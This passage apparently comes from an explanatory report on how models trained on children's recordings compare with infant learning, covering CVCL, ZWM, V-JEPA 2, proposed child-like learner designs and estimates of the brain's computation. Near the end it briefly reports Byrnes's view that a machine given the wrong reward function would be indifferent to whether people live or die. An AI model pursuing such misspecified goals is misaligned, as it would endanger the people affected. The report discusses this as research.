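Feng and Frank examined these differences more closely in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (October 2026). They trained 144 models, each on exactly 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes, and tested every model on new conversations from every home. Each child's models predicted that child's home best, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. This means they gave the words people actually used about 1.7 times (2^0.77) as much probability as they did in other homes. Six to twelve months later, the advantage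 was still 0.46 bits.

Most of this advantage came from vocabulary rather than from getting to know a family. About 95 per cent of it came from words that were missing from the model's training text, such as names and unusual objects, which made up only 6 per cent of the words in the test. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words found nearly the same pattern of similar and dissimilar homes. Its results for pairs of different homes had a correlation of 0.91 with the neural network's.

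The counting program also predicted the families' speech better than GPT-2 did until the training text reached somewhere between 400,000 and 1.6 million words, depending on how Feng and Frank trained GPT-2. With less text than that, a network of this kind gains little from being able to learn anything more complicated than which words follow which.

When Feng and Frank kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from up to 18 children, the models improved at vocabulary and at predicting speech from the whole group, but their grammar scores showed no clear trend. This suggests that one home is about as good as several for learning the basic grammar that such a small sample can teach.

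Toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid", as Frank says in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not designed for small amounts of text, so a network could do better, but even the BabyLM winners don't talk like three-year-olds.

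### A thousand days of speech

The family transcripts cover only a small part of each child's life, which could explain many of the failures. Princeton University's First 1,000 Days project set out to record nearly everything, using cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day until the children were nearly three. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the recordings from eight of the homes, with 6 to 27 million words from each home.

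The researchers trained a separate model, which they call a learning agent, for each child. It starts with random parameters and receives sound, not text, so it has to find the words for itself. One part of the model sorts every 20 milliseconds of speech into one of 512 categories that it forms itself. Another part learns to predict which category comes next. The researchers count a word as learned once the model has confidently predicted almost the whole word on 15 occasions.

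The model goes through the child's days in order. At the end of each day it replays samples of earlier speech, mostly recent, as the brain is thought to do during sleep. After each week, the researchers tested it on the following week's speech.

All eight models learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English, mostly within 12 to 15 months of the child's life. Their vocabularies also grew at about the same rate as the children's. Every month, parents marked which words their child understood on a standard list of several hundred. Child and model reached 10 per cent of the list, 20 per cent and so on an average of 22 days apart.

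This match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the model to each child. They chose the number of replays that made the model's progress most like the child's. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set the number of updates per hour, and the age at which the child knew half the list to set when the model began to learn words in earnest. They did not set the speed of vocabulary growth after it started as directly, and that speed matched only partly.

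The model and the children also learned different things. A parent marks "bottle" when the child seems to know what a bottle is, but the model has only learned to predict the sound of the word. The model's training audio was also easier than real speech, because the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a few clear women's voices, without background noise, overlapping speakers or natural intonation.

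The experiments that varied the amount of input are more informative. The researchers trained models for one child, whom they call Coral, on different fractions of the recordings. With 10 per cent of the recordings, or slightly less than an hour of speech a day, the model learned none of the 649 words by the age of two. With 30 per cent it learned 80, and with 70 per cent it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all of them. A researcher who had recorded Coral for an hour a day might have concluded that speech alone can't teach these words, when in fact the sample was too small. Too little data may also explain some failures on the BabyView transcripts, though those models received text and so had an easier task.

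Replay made a similar difference. The model learned few words when it processed each day's amount of speech only one to five times, and it needed about 25 to 30 times to do well. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so her model processed at least 250 million, more than most people hear by the age of twenty. Nobody knows whether infants rehearse speech anywhere near this much. If an infant hears eight hours of speech a day and sleeps for twelve, replaying it all 24 times during sleep would mean running it at 16 times the original speed. If the brain can't do this, it must learn more from each hearing than the model does.

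### What Sam saw when he heard "ball"

A child also has to learn what words refer to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a network this from video of one Australian boy, Sam, who wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking hours. The transcribed speech came to 37,500 utterances and 225,000 words, about a week's worth in a talkative home.

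The words often don't match the picture. In one example from MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), Sam is looking at a shape sorter while a parent says, "You like the string." The network therefore has to learn the meaning of a word such as "ball" from many uses of it, including some when no ball is in view.

The model, CVCL, consists of one network for images and one for words. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists is a number between −1 and 1. Training uses a batch of video frames with the utterances that went with them, and tries to pair them up correctly:

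P(utterance i | frame i) = exp(s_ii ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_ij ÷ τ)

Here s_ij is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, τ is a scaling number, and the sum covers every utterance in the batch. If there are four utterances, τ is 0.5, and a frame has a similarity of 0.8 with the right utterance and 0.2 with each of the others, the model gives the right one a probability of 53 per cent. The method, which has nothing in it specific to language, raises this probability during training by making frames more similar to the words that go with them and less similar to the rest.

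In the test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. In one version the pictures were frames from Sam's videos, and in the other they were objects on a white background, as in experiments with infants.

| Model | Sam's videos (22 words) | Objects on white (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
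| The same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| CVCL's image network, with people's labels for thousands of frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

In Sam's own surroundings, CVCL was nearly as good as a model trained on more than 10,000 times as many examples. It seems to have learned many of the words from ten to a hundred natural examples each. In the comparison with labelled frames, one clear label was as useful as at least seven ordinary utterances, which shows how much harder it is to learn from messy everyday speech.

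Outside those surroundings, the model was much weaker. On pictures with a white background, CVCL chose correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 words. CLIP's score was near-perfect, which is not surprising because it had trained on similar pictures, but infants also recognise such pictures without having seen many of them. CVCL also confused hands with sand, because the adults mostly mentioned Sam's hands when he was playing in the sand, whereas a child can feel that its hands are part of its body.

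Vong and colleagues claim only that simple association is enough to get word learning started, and their result supports this for common nouns. It weakens the argument that children need innate rules about what words can mean before they can learn any, but it doesn't exclude such rules, which might still explain why children generalise so much better than CVCL. Verbs are likely to be harder, because CVCL learns from still frames, which don't show movements such as throwing a ball. It also starts with a transcript in which the words are already separate, so it doesn't have to find them in speech.

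### Predicting the next moment

CVCL needs speech to learn, but infants seem to know a good deal about objects before they understand many words. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), which learns from video alone. "Zero-shot" means it can do a task without any examples of that task.

The first of the design's three principles is to predict how a scene changes while separating appearance from motion. The network receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another, taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds earlier or later, and has to fill in the rest. Each frame is a grid of 1,024 patches, so the network sees about 100 randomly chosen patches of the second. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. The complete frame shows what everything looks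 like, and the extra patches show where things have moved. To predict the missing patches accurately, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

The second principle is to get answers from the network by having it predict what would happen if something were slightly different. For example, a program can find the edges of a cup without using labelled pictures of cups. It moves one small patch of the cup and has the network predict the rest of the picture. The network predicts that the other parts of the cup will move too and the table will stay still, so the program marks everything that moved as one object.

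The third is to build harder tasks out of easier ones. ZWM follows a point from one frame to the next by making a small change at that point and finding where the prediction changes. It gets depth by applying the same method to the views from two eyes, because nearby things shift more between the two views than distant things do. ZWM also uses this method to pick out objects, as with the cup.

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on 868 hours (about three months of waking life) of BabyView video from 34 children. They also trained a version on 132 hours from one child.

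| Task | Result for the version trained on 34 children |
|---|---|
| Following points in real videos | Close to the best specialised programs, which learned from labelled data |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | Over 90% correct, better than GPT-4o and about as good as specialised programs that use one view |
| Picking out objects | About as good as several programs trained on labelled pictures, but worse than SAM 2, the best of them |
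| Predicting what happens when a hand moves one or two objects | Nearly 100% in almost every category |

The version trained on one child did about as well on most tasks. Results also changed little when the network was trained in a single pass through that child's videos in chronological order, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day. This test was much more lifelike than those used for most BabyLM entries, and curricula were neither helpful nor necessary.

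The last task is closest to the experiments with infants. It tests whether the network predicts that an object will hold together, fall or stay put when its support moves, and move when something pushes it. Like ZWM, V-JEPA 2, a video model from LeCun's former employer Meta, scored nearly 100 per cent after its usual training on a very large amount of video, but it did not after training on BabyView. ZWM learned from the same BabyView videos, so they must have contained enough information, which V-JEPA 2's method failed to extract.

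ZWM's 868 hours are similar to the roughly 900 hours a three-and-a-half-month-old has had to watch objects. But the infants in the drawbridge experiment remembered a box they could no longer see. ZWM works with two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory, so it can't be given that kind of test. Its predictions also blur when several things could happen next, which makes it unsuitable for planning far ahead. And it has no information about what things are called or used for.

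Much of ZWM's success comes from the programs that extract its answers, but it also depends on its special training method. When Aw and colleagues replaced the programs with a simple search for similar features, ZWM was only about as good as other networks that learn without labels. When they kept the programs but hid equal parts of both frames during training, it did much worse.

The claim that ZWM learned about objects from scratch needs qualifying. The network learned which patches move together, but people wrote the program that treats whatever moves together as an object. That rule is very close to Spelke's account, in which infants represent objects as bodies that hold together when they move. Aw and colleagues accept that part of their system is innate. They suggest that evolution could have supplied a few short programs like these, with children learning nearly all the content from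 experience, though children might also learn the programs. If evolution did supply them, LeCun would be right that babies learn how objects behave by watching, and Spelke would be right that babies start with some guidance about what to look for.

### A thousand hours that current methods can't use

ZWM's results do not show that networks can learn everything a baby's video contains. In July 2026, researchers from Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure launched the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, which applies the idea of BabyLM to vision-language models, networks that connect pictures with words. They provide about 1,000 hours of unedited video from head-mounted cameras worn by babies and young children. According to *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, methods that do very well on clean,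 carefully chosen data fell far short on these videos.

The difference from ZWM probably has to do with words. A network can learn how objects behave from anything that moves in a baby's video, so nearly every second is useful, but a word is useful only if the speaker is talking about something in view. According to Yeniçağ, Frank points out that babies also follow their parents' eyes and gestures, and listen to talk about things that aren't there. Tenenbaum, in the same report, says that BabyLM showed networks can learn grammar from limited data, but that current transformers get stuck on common sense, physical reasoning and social relations. ZWM is a transformer, so the architecture does not seem to be the obstacle, at least for simple physical events.

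### What a recording leaves out

A head camera records only sight and sound. It doesn't record the weight of a cup, the heat of soup, the feel of gripping something, or what the child was trying to do. A child who pushes a tower over knows that the push made it fall, but a network trained on the video has to infer the cause from the movement of a hand.

More importantly, the network can't choose what it experiences. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland says that children master language so quickly because they seek out experiences and adapt their learning to what they find. They put things in their mouths, crawl towards new toys and point at what interests them, and adults often respond by naming it. The child then hears the word while already looking at the right object, which removes much of the difficulty that CVCL had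 with Sam's videos.

A recording keeps some of this benefit. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that Sam's actions and attention helped their model, since the camera pointed wherever he turned his head. But Sam looked at what interested him, given what he already knew. The network might have learned more from a second look at the hands it confused with sand, but it had no way to get one.

It isn't clear how much active learning matters. ZWM learned a good deal about objects without touching any, and CVCL learned nouns without pointing at anything, but neither result shows that passive learning is as fast as active learning. To find out, researchers could let one network choose what to look at in a simulated home and give a second network the same images. If later tests showed that the first network learned faster, choosing itself would be helping, since both had seen the same images. If it learned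 no faster, any advantage of active learning would come from the images chosen.

### Innate structure, better objectives or better data?

For vision, the evidence favours improving the objective, which is what the network has to predict. ZWM did much better than V-JEPA 2 when both learned from the same children's videos. Before ZWM, the poor results of earlier methods could have seemed like evidence that infants need detailed innate knowledge of objects. The EgoBabyVLM results call for similar caution, because a new method might succeed with the existing videos. But ZWM relies on hand-written programs, so a small amount of innate structure may still be necessary. Nobody has yet shown that a network can learn such programs from a baby's experience.

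For language, the amount and kind of data are a more likely explanation for what the models fail to learn. Coral's model learned nearly the whole list from all of her recordings but nothing from a tenth of them. Models trained on the BabyView transcripts slowly learned grammar, but not what toddlers know about cups and tables. More transcripts may not help much with that, and video, touch and conversation would probably help more. The training objective matters too, since GPT-BERT does better than GPT-2 with 100 million words, although its winning entry also used different text.

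The evidence for innate grammar is the weakest, mainly because these studies hardly test it. They show that networks without a built-in grammar have trouble with rare constructions, but not that a built-in grammar would solve the problem. A direct test would train two networks on recordings as complete as Princeton's, one with Chomsky's kind of constraint and one without, and compare which learns to form questions like "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

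## What designs are now proposed for machines that learn like children?

The networks that trained on recordings of children couldn't choose what to look at, and people decided what each network should predict. Two proposals would leave more of these decisions to the machine. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik want a controller that switches between learning by watching and learning by doing, and they would use simulated evolution to design it. Steven Byrnes thinks that the brain is a general learner with a built-in teacher, and that programmers will eventually build something similar. No one has built either design in full, though researchers have built and tested parts of the first.

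### Learning by watching and by doing

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn essentially nothing after their release. Engineers collect the data, choose the order of the training stages, check the results and have to retrain the model when circumstances change, whereas a child does all of this for itself. The claim is a little too strong for agents that keep notes, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played unfamiliar games, but taking notes doesn't change a model's parameters.

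Their design has three parts. System A learns by observation. A task generator splits each piece of data into an input and a target, for example a sentence without its last word and the word itself. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

average of L(f_θ(input), target)

Here f_θ(input) is the network's prediction and L measures how wrong it is. Language models learn this way in pretraining, and so did the eight-month-olds who picked out invented words from a stream of syllables. But someone has to choose the data and the task, and it is hard to tell causes from coincidences by observation alone.

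System B learns by acting. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Infants learn to walk largely by trial and error, rolling and crawling first instead of copying how adults move. System B's weaknesses are that it usually needs a great many attempts and that somebody has to define the reward.

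Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a short description of a scene, such as where the cup is, in place of millions of pixels. System A can also predict what an action will do, which lets System B plan, and its prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring. System B in turn collects data for System A, just as a child who opens a cupboard to look for a biscuit also sees what else is inside.

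Some programs already combine the two kinds of learning. MuZero, from DeepMind, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. But its designers decided in advance how the two kinds would fit together, and Dupoux and colleagues want the machine to decide this itself.

### The controller

That is the job of System M, the "meta-controller". It receives a few signals, of three kinds, and responds by changing how the other systems learn. It doesn't process pictures or sounds. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the software that decides where data goes in a computer network.

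| Kind of signal | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (about the machine's own knowledge) | Something unexpected happens | Explore |
| Species-specific (from built-in detectors) | An adult makes eye contact and speaks in a high voice | Attend, and learn more from what follows |
| Somatic (from the body) | Pain | Drop the current plan, react, and learn from this one event |
| Somatic | Sleep | Disconnect the senses and replay memories |

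System M's responses determine which data reach System A, System B and a store of memories. They also determine whether each system is learning or only making predictions and choosing actions, and what reward it gets.

For example, a toddler might see another child get music out of a toy by pressing a lever. The other child's face and voice trigger built-in detectors, so System M sends this part of the scene to System A, which learns that pressing the lever produces music. System M then makes the music a goal for System B, which tries to press the lever. The first attempts fail because the toddler's arm is positioned differently from the other child's, and System A has to work out which of the toddler's own movements would have the same effect. If the toddler stops making progress, System M can switch back to watching. At night, System M replays the day's attempts.

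System M doesn't learn. Evolution fixes its rules, which amount to a table listing the switches to set for each signal. Dupoux and colleagues argue that even a fixed controller could support advanced kinds of learning. In learning from imagination, for example, the controller would feed the other two systems from memory instead of the senses, send their actions to a simulation instead of the muscles, and have them learn from the imagined attempts that succeed. They also point out that many of the signals are simple to compute. An infant's preference for faces, for instance, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

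EMPA's failures without deliberate exploration are some evidence that a machine needs to control its own learning. But EMPA followed only one rule for exploring, and nobody has shown that a controller like System M can manage several kinds of learning at once.

### Evolving the starting state

The three systems depend on each other, which makes them hard to start. System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs System A's descriptions, and System M needs sensible signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would solve this with two loops, one inside the other. Let φ be the machine's "genome":

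A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

The first line builds a newborn machine from the genome, φ. The second line is the inner loop, called development, in which Systems A and B learn from the environment under the control of System M. At the end of the machine's life, a program scores its performance. The outer loop, called evolution, changes φ to improve the score. People write only the environments and the scoring rule.

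Turing had much the same plan for his child machine, except that an experimenter would judge each version and could work out how to fix its weaknesses. The automatic version loses that advantage because a whole life produces only one score. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that the search would take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of pieces of data, for a total of at least 10^12 pieces. That is about 5,000 times the number of words an adult has encountered. The finished machine might learn from as little data as a child, but only because the search that produced it had used so much.

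Time is another difficulty. If each life lasted three years and the simulation ran a thousand times faster than real time, a million lives would take 3,000 years on one computer, or a year on 3,000 computers. The simulated world would also have to be realistic, and people who can teach are especially hard to simulate. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied. They say researchers have mostly studied this kind of two-level search in fairly simple cases. They call their design a "tentative blueprint" and think that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are "probably decades away".

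If the search worked, researchers wouldn't need to find out exactly what children start with. They could specify the kind of world a learner has to cope with and let the search find a suitable starting state. This would make the fourth step in the argument for child machines easier to accept, but it is still only a hope.

### Predicting without drawing every pixel

LeCun has worked mainly on System A. According to The Next Web, he argues that a program can't learn to understand video by predicting every pixel, because too much of the detail is unpredictable. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which is a picture with a faint ball in both places.

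His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what the machine has observed into a list of numbers, and does the same for what it has to predict. A second network, the predictor, tries to get from one list to the other:

loss = distance between Predictor(Encoder(observed part)) and Encoder(hidden part)

The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as where each drop will land when a drink spills. But it could also reduce the loss to zero by producing the same useless list for every picture, so the training method has to prevent this. V-JEPA 2, the video model that LeCun's group built at Meta, does so partly by using a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the target.

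V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). After training on another 62 hours of robot data, a version of it could control robot arms in two laboratories where it had never trained. It completed 65 to 80 per cent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. This shows that a world model learned mostly by watching can help a machine act after little practice. But a million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Engineers also had to plan the two stages of training, and System M is supposed to make such planning unnecessary.

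ZWM, the network that learned from children's head cameras, challenges LeCun's argument. It predicts pixels, yet it did better than V-JEPA 2 when both learned from the same videos. Its predictions do sometimes blur, as LeCun would expect, but it is given some patches of the frame it has to predict, and these show much of how things have moved. So LeCun has identified a real problem, but JEPA isn't the only solution, and it has not been the best one at the scale of a child's experience.

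In October 2026, LeCun and four co-authors proposed H-JEPA, a stack of such models meant to plan further ahead. Each level predicts further into the future than the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the next level down.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which develops world models based on JEPA. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI has raised $1.03 billion, and that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the idea behind JEPA but found current models brittle. According to The Next Web, LeCun told a conference in Paris that AMI's video models can already tell when something impossible happens, much like the infants who watched the drawbridge. He expects the first uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in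 developing world model* (2026), he says there is still a "huge gap" between systems that understand language and those that understand the real world. AMI is still doing research and has announced no products or timetable, as its co-founder Michael Rabbat confirmed in Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds a world model and makes plans. He thinks it learns from scratch, so it produces little of use at birth. The steering subsystem contains fixed rules from evolution. It produces reflexes and supplies the reward function, for example by making pain bad and food good when one is hungry.

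Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, explains the theory in an essay for Asterisk. Animals evolved to find intermediate things rewarding, such as play, exploration and company, because rewards for survival or having children would come too late to teach them anything. To provide these rewards, the steering subsystem needs its own senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, can detect movement, threats and faces before the cortex has learned what a face is.

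It is hard to explain how fixed rules can apply to things that did not exist when those rules evolved. Marblestone, for example, would be ashamed to make a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, yet no gene can specify what a scientist is. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors". Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for laughing, crying or flinching, and can use any concept in the world model to do so.

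### How a smile could teach the idea of a friend

Suppose a baby's superior colliculus detects a face. The steering subsystem makes looking at it rewarding, so the baby looks at a lot of faces, and the cortex learns to tell people apart. Suppose also that the steering subsystem has a crude signal for friendly company, which comes on when a smiling face is close by during play. (Marblestone says there may be innate rules of this kind, but not exactly what they are.)

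Later, the child sometimes meets a girl called Maya at the playground. A Thought Assessor tries to predict the friendliness signal from the concepts that are active in the child's mind. The simplest rule that would work gives every concept a weight. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the active concepts, and after each visit the weight of every active concept changes:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (signal − prediction)

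Maya comes on every other visit. The signal is 1 when she is there and 0 when she isn't. Both weights start at zero.

| Visit | Is Maya there? | Weight of "Maya" afterwards | Weight of "playground" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | No | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | No | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 20 | No | 0.96 | 0.02 |

One visit isn't enough for the Thought Assessor to distinguish Maya from the playground as the cause of the signal, but after 20 visits it has linked the signal to Maya. If a parent now says that Maya is coming to tea, the concept "Maya" becomes active and the Thought Assessor predicts the signal at almost full strength, even though the child sees no smile. The steering subsystem can use this prediction to produce a reward, so the child looks forward to the visit. As the child makes more friends, the cortex may form a concept of what they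 have in common, and that concept can acquire a weight in the same way, so the steering subsystem doesn't need its own concept of a friend.

The same process would explain why people flinch at the words "There's a spider on your back". The innate reflex responds only to something like a small, dark object moving quickly towards the body. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict the flinch can connect it to the concept of a spider, and so to the word.

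A computer model shows how a simple innate cue could start such a process. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed that infants might have a built-in detector for when one thing makes another move. The thing that causes the movement is often a hand, so the detector can label hands for the rest of the system. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the system can then learn to judge where someone is looking. A cue like this might have helped CVCL, the network that confused Sam's hands with sand.

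Some evidence from animals also fits Byrnes's theory. When a young songbird practises, dopamine neurons in its brain signal whether each note is closer to or further from the song it remembers hearing from an adult. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned, as the theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the brain centre where the flies learn associations. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect most of the innate rules to be. None of this shows that people have Thought Assessors for friendship or shame. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from confirmed, and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

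### Rewards or the learning algorithm?

Marblestone thinks the theory could help explain how children learn so much from so little. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that his "personal hunch" is that AI researchers have neglected what the brain trains itself to do. Most AI models have a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have given parts of the brain many different objectives and switched them on at different ages, so that a child learns the right things in the right order.

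This would also avoid the limit Turing noticed on how much rewards and punishments can teach. A brain with hundreds of internal signals gets much more feedback than a program that receives one score at the end of a game. The comparison of ZWM with V-JEPA 2 supports Marblestone to some extent, because ZWM used a different objective and learned far more from the same videos. But ZWM's objective is also mathematically simple, so the result doesn't show that a learner needs a large collection of evolved objectives.

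Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone is using, gives more weight to the learning algorithm. In the discussion below his post *We need a field of reward function design*, he says people can do many things language models can't, such as founding and running innovative companies, "but not because of their reward functions". He thinks quite a simple reward function would be enough for a machine far more capable than people. He studies reward functions because they determine a machine's goals, and he expects a machine with the wrong one to be indifferent to whether people live or die. For example, if the programmers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, rewarded it for losing instead of winning, the same learning algorithm would make it extremely good at losing.

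The example shows that a reward function can change what a program learns without making it a better learner. But some rewards affect the speed of learning. Oudeyer's robot dog got a reward for making progress, so it stayed away from things it already knew or couldn't learn. Marblestone's hunch is more plausible for rewards like this, and for those that direct a baby's attention to faces and voices, than for rewards that only indicate whether an outcome was good.

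Byrnes thinks that the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In his comments on Knoche's post, he says that brains, unlike language models, keep learning throughout life and plan with a world model, and that language models acquire behaviour in pretraining by directly imitating data, which brains don't do. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his test of what is missing is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects brain-like superintelligent AI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could arrive earlier or later than that.

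### How to tell the explanations apart

Both designs include a learned world model and a fixed controller shaped by evolution, and Dupoux and colleagues' species-specific signals would fit easily into Byrnes's steering subsystem. The designs differ in their starting state. Dupoux and colleagues would evolve the initial parameters of Systems A and B, and say that no animal starts with a random network. Byrnes thinks the cortex starts without useful content, a view that Tenenbaum and many evolutionary psychologists reject.

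Dupoux and colleagues suggest measuring how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language. These tests would show whether a machine learns like a child, but not why. To find out why, researchers could build a basic learner with random initial parameters, a simple reward for curiosity and a fixed training schedule. They could then put it in a simulated home, change one feature at a time and give every version the same amount of experience.

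| Change to the basic learner | Who would expect it to help most |
|---|---|
| Many innate rewards, switched on at different ages | Marblestone |
| A controller that chooses the data and the kind of learning | Dupoux and colleagues |
| Evolved initial parameters | Dupoux and colleagues |
| A learning algorithm closer to the brain's | Byrnes |

The tests should include skills that the innate rewards don't directly encourage. A machine with a reward for looking at faces will learn about faces sooner, so it would be more informative if it also learned to use an unfamiliar tool in fewer attempts. Nobody can run the last comparison yet, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. If the other three changes made little difference, that would only weakly favour Byrnes, since the researchers might have chosen the wrong rewards or not run the evolution for long enough.

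### Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation

Some investors are already funding research into learning from less data. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, raised $180 million in January 2026. In October it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more sample-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The lower end is close to the ratio of a model's training text to the words an adult has encountered, but that ratio leaves out everything else that people bring to a task.

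Flapping Airplanes wants to try new loss functions and perhaps replace gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. It is also writing its own software to get more performance from Nvidia's chips, so not all of its funding is for making machines learn more like people. It has no product yet. Stanciuc mentions other start-ups with related aims, including Flourish, which wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

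Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation in 2026. The company wants models that keep learning from experience and need 100 times less data. It also plans to automate its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It raised its first $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*, and in August it was seeking up to $500 million more, Axios (2026) reported from a regulatory filing.

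Coverage of both companies describes plans and funding but no measured improvement in sample efficiency. Core Automation's hundredfold reduction in training data is a target. Even if the company reached it, a model that now trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens would still need 4 × 10^11, about 2,000 times as many as an adult has encountered.

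## How much computing hardware would such a learner need?

A machine that learns from as little data as a child may still need a great deal of computation. The usual estimate is based on how powerful a computer would have to be to do the brain's work. A common central answer is 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Thirty years at that speed comes to 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the largest known training run. If these figures are right, AI companies already have far more hardware than such a machine needs, but they lack the software. Byrnes thinks that even one gaming computer may be enough, but his case rests on a guess about how much less computation it takes to run an algorithm directly than to simulate nerve cells.

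### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) compares four methods of answering that question. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast AI.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between nerve cells and work out the arithmetic needed to reproduce them | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
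| Functional | Find what it costs a program to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up | About 10^14 calculations per second, in an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit | At most about 10^22 erased bits per second |
| Communication | Estimate the traffic between brain cells, then apply the ratio of arithmetic to traffic in existing computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts |

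Moravec estimated that a program needs 10^9 calculations per second to do what the retina does, and multiplied by 100,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the rest of the brain may work differently from the retina. The limit method gives only an upper bound. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith did not check the communication method in detail.

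None of these methods gives the minimum hardware needed, because a machine that solved the same problems differently might need far less.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to its synapses and makes the neurons on the other side more or less likely to fire. The simplest version of the calculation is

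FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

The synapse count is based on about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. One study of the brain's energy use estimated that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times per second on average. It found that an average of only 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, so the rate of about 100 assumed in many older estimates is too high.

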